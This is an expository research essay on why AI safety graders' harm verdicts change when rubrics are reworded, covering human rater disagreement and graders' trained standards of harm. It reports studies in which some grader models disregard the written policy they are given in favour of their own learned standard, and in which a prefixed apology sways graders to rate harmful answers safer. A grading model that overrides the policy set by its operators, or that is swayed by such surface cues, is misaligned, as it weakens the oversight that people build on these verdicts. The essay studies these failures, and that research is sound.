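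Individual people can therefore be very sensitive to wording when they judge harm. However, the wording of the request changed while the raters' instructions stayed the same, which is closer to paraphrasing an answer than to rewording a rubric. Some of the differences may also be defensible, because a request that sounds like an engineering problem could suggest a different user from one that mentions ignoring alarms.

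The data don't settle whether people were less consistent about harm than about the general quality of answers. A rater was counted as inconsistent on a pair of similar items if their two scores were at least 15 points apart. Across all raters, this happened for 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, which covers harm, and 20% in PRISM, which covers general quality. But the typical PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 37% of their own pairs, compared with 56% for the typical PRISM rater. PRISM's overall figure presumably depends heavily on a few raters with many consistent pairs. The researchers also used a looser definition of similarity for PluriHarms, so its pairs had more room for legitimate differences.

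In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes harm labels more permissive. Part of the relationship may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

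### Error to remove or information to keep

Exam boards treat differences between examiners as error, and some researchers recommend doing the same with human labels in AI. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) criticize developers for rarely treating these labels as measurements with systematic error. They use the many-facet Rasch model to correct for raters' severity and their tendency to favor middle scores. This correction is well justified when each answer has only two or three raters, because they may all happen to be strict.

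Wang and colleagues think that this approach can discard valuable information. In DICES, they compared the crowd's labels with those of trust and safety experts, whose verdicts usually count as the truth. They argue that the experts know the company's policies, while a large and varied crowd can recognize harms from its own experience that a few experts would miss. They also argue that pushing raters toward agreement doesn't make the labels more correct when people really do differ on the subject.

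Which view is right depends on the kind of disagreement. When someone rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100, the difference doesn't reflect a perspective that needs preserving. Someone who consistently objects to chatbots giving financial advice does have such a perspective, because they would still object if they had unlimited time and perfect instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest testing responses for consistency first, and applying methods that preserve diverse opinions only to those that pass.

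Their test can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. In their example, three annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each could answer repeated questions consistently, so the test would not reveal that their scores measure three different things. The remedy would be clearer instructions, not a record of three points of view. The example also shows that people can disagree about the meaning of helpfulness, as they do about harm.

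Differences in strictness are the hardest to classify. A Rasch correction can estimate how an average rater would have scored each answer, but the average depends on whom the developer hired. If Latino raters flag more conversations than white men do, a pool with more Latino raters will have a lower threshold for harm. The correction removes the effect of which rater happened to score which answer, but it can't determine where the threshold should be, which is a policy decision.

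If a benchmark gives each answer a single correct label, a verdict shared by 49% of raters is marked wrong. If the grader flips its verdict on that answer, the flip counts the same as one on an answer that everyone considers dangerous, though the second is far more worrying. Researchers could avoid this by reporting flips separately for divisive and undisputed answers.

### From divided people to an unstable grader

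Human disagreement could reach a grader through the labels it learned from. Suppose 60% of annotators would fail a piece of ordinary medical advice and 40% would pass it. If three of them vote on each answer, the majority fails it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Across many similar pieces of advice, about two-thirds of the labels would be "unsafe" and a third "safe", and a model could find no reason for the difference in the text. Three votes only reduce the minority share from 40% to about 35%, whereas with 101 voters about 98% of the labels would agree.

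A grader trained on mixed labels may end up nearly undecided on answers that raters disagree about. Suppose it gives a piece of medical advice a 60% chance of being unsafe, which is 0.4 logits, and reports the more likely verdict. A rewording that lowers the grader's score by 0.5 logits reduces that chance to 48% and changes the verdict to safe. For an answer that 95% of people would fail, which starts at 2.9 logits, the same rewording lowers the chance only to 92%. If the grader's probabilities matched the human split exactly, this rewording would flip the verdict on every answer that 50% to 62% of people would fail, and on no others.

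If the labels came from people with two different standards, the grader may have learned both, and the wording of the rubric could determine which one it applies. For example, "unqualified advice" might favor the standard of people who object to any medical advice, while "dangerous content" might favor that of people who object only to bad medical advice. These two phrases arguably set different policies, but subtler differences in wording could have a similar effect.

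However, neither route is inevitable. A developer can have a small team apply a single policy, so the labels don't reflect disagreement among the wider public. A model can also learn the majority view and apply it with confidence. Raters' individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large dataset, so a grader is more likely to learn widely shared reactions to wording.

Models seem to disagree less about harm than people do. For *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models and a group of people rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. For a typical association, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.61 among the models and 1.00 among the people. The models avoided the top score, which could have artificially reduced this spread. But their average ratings varied more across associations than people's did, so they weren't just rating everything near the middle of the scale.

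*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) cites other evidence that models disagree less than people about safety. In its own test on *BeaverTails*, any two models still gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same family. These results show that models reproduce only part of the disagreement among people. Because both compare different models, they don't show how often a rewording would change a single model's verdict.

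### Do the answers that divide people flip?

If human disagreement makes graders fragile, rewording should flip their verdicts more often on answers that people disagree about. No published study appears to have tested this for safety rubrics, but several results are relevant.

Movva and colleagues provide some support for the first step. GPT-4's safety scores had a correlation of up to 0.61 with the share of people who flagged each conversation. When the researchers reduced the scores to yes/no verdicts, GPT-4 was closer to the overall average than about four-fifths of individual raters were. A model's score can therefore partly reflect how divided people are. But even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained, so many conversations that split the raters evenly would not have had a middling score.

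Another of their tests counts against the idea that wording leads a grader to apply a particular group's standard. They asked GPT-4 which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation less safe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the correct ones. If it had learned separate standards for these groups, it couldn't report them when asked. The test doesn't rule out standards that differ by something other than ethnicity, such as attitudes to professional advice, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

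Zhang's results loosely fit the prediction, because the least stable verdicts were on copyright, where Zhang thinks people could reasonably disagree. But without human labels, we can't tell whether the replies with unstable verdicts were the ones people would have disagreed about. *Paved with True Intents* has a similar limitation. People agreed only moderately about its borderline requests, which a safety classifier had got wrong, but without an agreement figure for the requests the classifier got right, it isn't clear that the borderline ones were unusually divisive.

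The best evidence against the prediction comes from Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries, in which people and models had trouble with different judgments. If the same is true of harm, knowing which answers people disagree about wouldn't help much in predicting which model verdicts will flip when the wording changes. However, the study didn't test rewording.

Researchers could test this directly with DICES. A grader would judge all 350 conversations under ten neutral rewordings of a safety rubric, with repeated runs to measure noise. Researchers could then compare how often verdicts flip, beyond that noise, for conversations that split the raters evenly and for those on which nearly everyone agreed. Ten wordings with three runs each would take only 10,500 verdicts per grader.

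A positive result would need careful interpretation, because people may be evenly split for two reasons. Everyone may find a reply borderline, or half may be sure that it is harmful and half sure that it is fine. Judgments of borderline replies should flip under almost any theory, since a small change in strictness is enough. To support mixed standards as the explanation, researchers would need to show that judgments of firmly contested replies also flip, and that they flip together when the wording favors one side. The existing "unsure" option may not separate the two cases, since Niu and colleagues found that it was not the most likely response at any level of harm. Asking raters how confident they were would work better.

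Even a clear link between disagreement among raters and flipped verdicts would explain only why some safety verdicts are unstable. Disagreement should also make helpfulness verdicts easy to flip, for example when one person finds an answer thorough and another finds it long-winded. To explain why safety verdicts might be more fragile than helpfulness verdicts, researchers would need helpfulness ratings of the same conversations from an equally large pool of raters, and those ratings would have to be less divided than the harm ratings.

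## The grader's own trained standard of harm

Most models that grade safety have gone through safety training themselves, so they have already learned which requests to refuse and which topics to handle cautiously before a developer writes a rubric. Their verdicts may therefore be a compromise between this learned standard of harm and the written one.

Training seems to create this caution. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones. In two families of open models, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, the raw models barely refused anything, and the gap grew with each stage of the training that turns them into assistants. The study tested models that answer questions, so its results suggest where a competing standard could come from but don't show whether one affects grading.

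A trained standard of harm doesn't by itself make a grader's verdicts fragile, since a grader that ignored the rubric would give the same verdicts however the rubric was worded. An explanation of fragility must also say why rewording the rubric changes how much the grader relies on it rather than on its own standard.

### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol measured how models' standards compare with people's. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions ranged from mild ones, such as whether a comment is respectful, to whether it dehumanizes a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. One was whether the comment is hate speech. A Rasch analysis of the human ratings gave each comment a level of hatefulness and each question a difficulty. They then held those values fixed and estimated how readily nine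 models flagged a subset of 70 comments.

All nine models flagged more readily than the median person. GPT-5.4 was 0.18 logits from the scale's zero point, and Llama 3.3 70B was 1.27. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about 3.6 times those of a rater at zero. The eight models that the researchers could retest with each question in a separate prompt still flagged more readily than a rater at zero. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), which could reflect newer training methods or better judgment.

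Relative to their overall tendency to flag comments, all nine models were more likely to label a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to label it dehumanizing or a call for violence or mass killing. For example, 65% of people but only two of the nine models labeled a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanizing. People and models both labeled another comment, about violence against disabled people, as violent, but 75% of people and only one model said that it also called for mass killing.

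On the questions about extreme content, the models may have followed the wording of the questions more closely than people did. Some people may have said that a comment "calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people" because it was vile in other ways. But although the hate speech question came with a definition that requires hostile and malicious language, the models tended to apply the label whenever negative language appeared near a mention of an identity group. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that this tendency comes from safety training, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

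The trained standard may be strongest where a question uses a familiar label. "Hate speech" is a standard category in content policies, while the question about mass killing describes a specific act. The standard also seems to vary by subject. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall tendency predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single correction for strictness would therefore leave many of the differences between models and people.

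### Answers out of order

Most of the questions offered five answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each higher answer should require a more hateful comment, but the models' thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanizing, violence and mass killing.

For example, suppose a question has three answers, "no", "unsure" and "yes", with the threshold between "no" and "unsure" at 1 logit and the threshold between "unsure" and "yes" at −1. A comment at 0 logits gets "no" 42% of the time, "unsure" 16% and "yes" 42%. "Unsure" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is, so it doesn't work as a middle category.

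The models nevertheless agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so close agreement between graders doesn't show that a scale works as intended. However, the disorder is poor evidence of a trained standard, because people had similar trouble with these questions. Getting a working scale from the human ratings required merging the five answers to each of the three questions into two, possibly because a comment either contains a call for violence or doesn't.

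Most of the models also flagged comments less readily when Sachdeva and Boudol reordered the questions to put the one about mass killing first and the mildest ones toward the end. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84, which would lower an even chance to between 43% and 35%. The reordered prompt, as printed in the paper, also omits an example from the question about dehumanizing, so the order wasn't quite the only change, but the questions' meaning stayed almost the same.

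The study has no helpfulness scale, so it can't show whether models depart from people's standards more on harm than on helpfulness, or whether reordering questions would matter less for helpfulness than for harm.

### Explaining a word and changing a rule

Sachdeva and Boudol's questions left the models plenty of room for judgment, whereas Alloula and colleagues tested what happens when a written policy contradicts the grader's training. They divide a safety verdict into two steps. The grader first works out what a request means and how serious it is, then applies the policy to decide whether it is safe. A grader can fail at the first step because it doesn't know a slang term, or at the second because it understands the request but doesn't apply the policy.

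To test the first step, they used 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from many of the 13 graders' training data. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a grader catches most unsafe requests without raising many false alarms. Explanations taken from other requests made little difference. Explaining regional terms in 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese didn't consistently help either, probably because most of the graders had already learned them. Graders also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. Graders can evidently use new information about terms their training didn't cover.

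Changing the policy worked less well. The original policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most topics, it allowed neutral information and prohibited more serious content. Removing the policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. This could mean the graders ignored the policy, or only that it matched what they had already learned.

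Alloula and colleagues therefore wrote two policies that departed from common practice. One classed all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of the five topics as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual requests, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts under the new policies, when they should have changed more than 15%. Because the 5% counts every changed verdict, right or wrong, the share of correct changes may have been smaller. Some graders were consistently more responsive than others, with GPT-5.2 among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

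### Ball sports and neutral labels

Alloula and colleagues tested whether these failures only showed that the graders were bad at following unusual instructions. They wrote an absurd policy under which content was unsafe if it mentioned a ball sport and safe otherwise. Most of the graders applied it to texts about sports and school subjects with more than 95% accuracy, although two specialized safety graders did worse.

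The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, many of them harmful. None mentioned sports, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most graders got nearly all of them right, but several, including both Claude models, got at least 15% wrong. This is good evidence that some graders have a competing standard, because the rule was simple and the failures appeared when the content was harmful.

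The other graders did label plainly harmful requests "safe" because the policy required it, so their trained standard can be overridden. Perhaps when a policy looks like an ordinary safety policy, a grader applies the familiar version and misses the differences, while a rule about ball sports is too strange to confuse with anything it has learned.

The test with neutral labels fits this explanation. Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked the graders to sort requests into categories "1" and "2" under the same rules. Changing the rules then flipped more than twice as many verdicts as it had with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

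More changes didn't always mean better grading, though. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe items, improved in eight of ten comparisons under the two altered policies. It rose from 57.5% to 68.1% for requests judged under the first policy. But it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing, when the graders judged the chatbots' answers to the multilingual requests under the second.

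The neutral prompt also changed more than the labels. The original prompt had graders decide how serious the content was and then translate that into a verdict, while the neutral prompt stated directly which content belonged in each category. Some of the improvement may come from this clearer layout. The two prompts did equally well with the original policy, but that is weak evidence against a layout effect, because graders could apply that policy from memory. A cleaner test would keep the direct layout and change only the labels.

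### A boundary or a set of associations

The trained standard may not be a coherent idea of harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models compare an answer with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The apology removed nothing harmful, so the two were equally safe, but most models preferred the apologetic copy. The effect was much smaller when the models compared two different answers. Making answers longer without changing their meaning had little effect.

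Graders probably associate apologies with safety because chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request. A grader that has learned this association can agree with people on ordinary examples but fail when an apology comes before harmful instructions. Its standard of harm would then consist partly of surface cues, which a rubric might unintentionally strengthen or weaken.

Evidence from content moderation is harder to interpret. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested how more than 20 models moderated comments under the rules of four imaginary platforms. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.72 under a shopping site's rules but 0.51 under those of an esports chat that allowed most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have overridden the permission to insult.

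But the esports rules also prohibited fewer of the common offenses, and precision falls when violations become rarer. A grader that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable comments has a precision of 0.73 if 40% of comments break the rules and 0.50 if 20% do. A drop like GPT-4.1's could therefore occur without any conflict with training. Dong and colleagues also point to the difficulty of applying changing rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.03, which suggests that unfamiliarity was a small part of the problem.

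The competition might also come from the order of priority among a model's instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a moderation policy in a prompt as one layer in a hierarchy, which a model should follow only where it agrees with the layers above. A grader could interpret an unusual policy correctly and still apply its developer's rules instead, in which case more detailed definitions would help little.

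### How a rigid grader could still be sensitive to wording

Small edits can change graders' verdicts a lot, which is puzzling if graders keep to their own standard. Zhang's twelve prompts changed one model's harmful rate by up to 24.2 points. The contrast appears even within one model family. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, and its predecessor was among the least responsive models in Alloula and colleagues' tests.

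One hypothesis is that training fixes roughly how harmful each answer seems to the grader, while the wording of the rubric moves the cutoff between safe and unsafe. In Rasch terms, the log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict are *H* − *C*, where *H* is how harmful the answer seems and *C* is the cutoff. Suppose a rewording with a sterner tone lowers *C* from 0 to −1. With invented values of *H*, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict changes as follows:

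| Answer | *H* | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information about self-harm | −4 | 2% | 5% |
| Borderline paraphrase of a novel | −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Instructions for building a bomb | 4 | 98% | 99% |

The verdict on the borderline answer changes, and the other two stay the same. On a benchmark with many borderline answers, many verdicts would change, even though the grader still ranks the answers in the same order.

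Suppose that under a new policy, neutral information about self-harm counts as unsafe. A shift of one logit is far too small to make the grader flag it. Lowering the cutoff below −4 would, but the grader would then flag nearly everything. A policy that makes self-harm safe and sexual content unsafe is harder still, because the grader would have to score them in a different order, which no single cutoff can produce. The grader would look rigid in Alloula and colleagues' tests and fragile in Zhang's.

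This could also explain why so many verdicts flipped, almost all in the same direction, when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The two policies differed mainly in how much risk they tolerated, so moving a cutoff would be enough to cause these flips, especially since many of the cases were ambiguous.

Several other results fit this explanation. One set of Zhang's wordings was stricter for nearly every model and prompt type, and the models' safety rankings mostly stayed the same. In Weng and colleagues' study, safety scores before and after rewording had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. Adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Official-sounding text may make a grader stricter even when it adds no rule, although ordinary noise could account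 for much of the 10.5%.

Zhang's data also allow a rough check on whether wording changes only the cutoff. If it did, a stricter prompt would flag everything a more lenient one flagged, and more. Given the published harmful rates, the average kappa between pairs of prompts would then be about 0.76. The actual average was 0.62. Differences in strictness could therefore explain much of the disagreement between prompts but probably not all of it, unless the rest is noise between identical runs, which Zhang didn't measure.

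The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the differences between categories. A uniform change in strictness should have affected cybercrime as well as copyright, but the harmful rate moved more than ten times as far for copyright as for cybercrime. The hypothesis could still be correct if nearly all the cybercrime replies were either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, which is plausible but untested.

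Weng and colleagues' results on clear cases fit the hypothesis less well. Where the strict and lenient human labels agreed, rewording still flipped 2.7% to 6.5% of the small graders' verdicts beyond noise, about the same share as across all cases. If rewording mainly affects borderline cases, that share should have been lower. A case that is clear to people may be borderline for a grader, but giving that explanation every time a clear case flips would make the hypothesis impossible to test. For any two graders, fewer than 20% of the cases that flipped in either one flipped in both, so if trained boundaries are responsible, each model seems to have its own.

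Alloula and colleagues found that three neutral rewordings of their prompt barely changed most graders' accuracy. The hypothesis predicts this only if those rewordings happened not to affect strictness, or if new false alarms and newly caught harm canceled out. The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different graders, prompts and content.

### What would refute the hypothesis

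The simplest test of whether a rewording moved the grader's cutoff is whether verdicts flip mostly in one direction, either from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. If a rewording produced 40 flips beyond ordinary noise and they split 36 to 4, a moving cutoff would be a good explanation. A split of 20 to 20 would count strongly against it, because the new wording would have changed which answers the grader considered harmful without making it stricter or more lenient overall. Researchers should measure how borderline each answer is from repeated runs under the original wording, so that they can't decide afterward that every answer that flipped must have been borderline.

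Another test would compare two policy changes that should each flip 20% of verdicts on the same set of answers. One would only change the level of risk the policy allows. The other would make one topic acceptable and another unacceptable. The affected answers would be equally close to the grader's original boundary in both cases. The hypothesis predicts that graders will follow the first change much more closely. If they follow both equally well, the hypothesis is wrong.

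Neither test would show that safety training is the cause. To check this, researchers could take versions of one open model from before and after safety training, give both the same practice in following rubrics, and compare them as graders. If the earlier version resisted unusual policies just as strongly, the standard must have come from somewhere else, such as the ordinary text from which the model first learned what people call harmful.

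### Does helpfulness have a trained standard too?

Graders have a standard of harm, but that alone doesn't explain why safety judgments might be more fragile than helpfulness judgments. Developers also train models extensively to give answers that people like, so a grader probably has its own standard for a good answer too.

Some evidence suggests that habits from training compete with rubrics on general quality too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept each level's description, so that the lowest number could mean the best answer. A grader that relied only on the descriptions should have given the same ratings, apart from noise, once the researchers converted the scores back. Across 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, the reversal never improved agreement and often reduced it. The graders' association of high numbers with good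 answers apparently affects their scores even when the rubric reverses the scale. That habit concerns how scales are numbered, though, so it isn't quite a standard of helpfulness.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics list several criteria without specifying how to resolve conflicts between them. If one answer is safer and another is more concise, a grader still picks a winner, which means applying a weighting that nobody wrote down. Judgments of overall quality depend heavily on such weightings. Alloula and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Murugadoss and others in which the best graders did better without detailed instructions, which would be expected if they had already learned a usable standard.

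The grader's trained standards of harm and helpfulness may still differ in how often they conflict with a rubric. Most helpfulness rubrics reward accuracy, relevance and completeness, as training already does. If a rewording makes such a rubric slightly less clear, the grader can rely on its training and reach the same verdict. Safety policies vary more between companies, countries and products, so relying on training is more likely to produce a verdict that conflicts with the policy. On this account, safety judgments would be fragile mainly under policies that depart from the grader's training, and could be at least as stable as helpfulness judgments under conventional policies.

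Researchers could test this by giving graders both conventional and unconventional rubrics for each dimension. An unconventional helpfulness rubric might fail every answer longer than 50 words, however informative, and an unconventional safety rubric might prohibit all medical advice. Researchers would need to reword each rubric several ways without changing its meaning, and run each version once with its usual labels and once with the neutral labels "1" and "2". If judgments under the unconventional rubrics are equally unstable on both dimensions, and neutral labels help both equally, then graders have comparable trained standards for safety and helpfulness, and those standards can't explain a difference in fragility.
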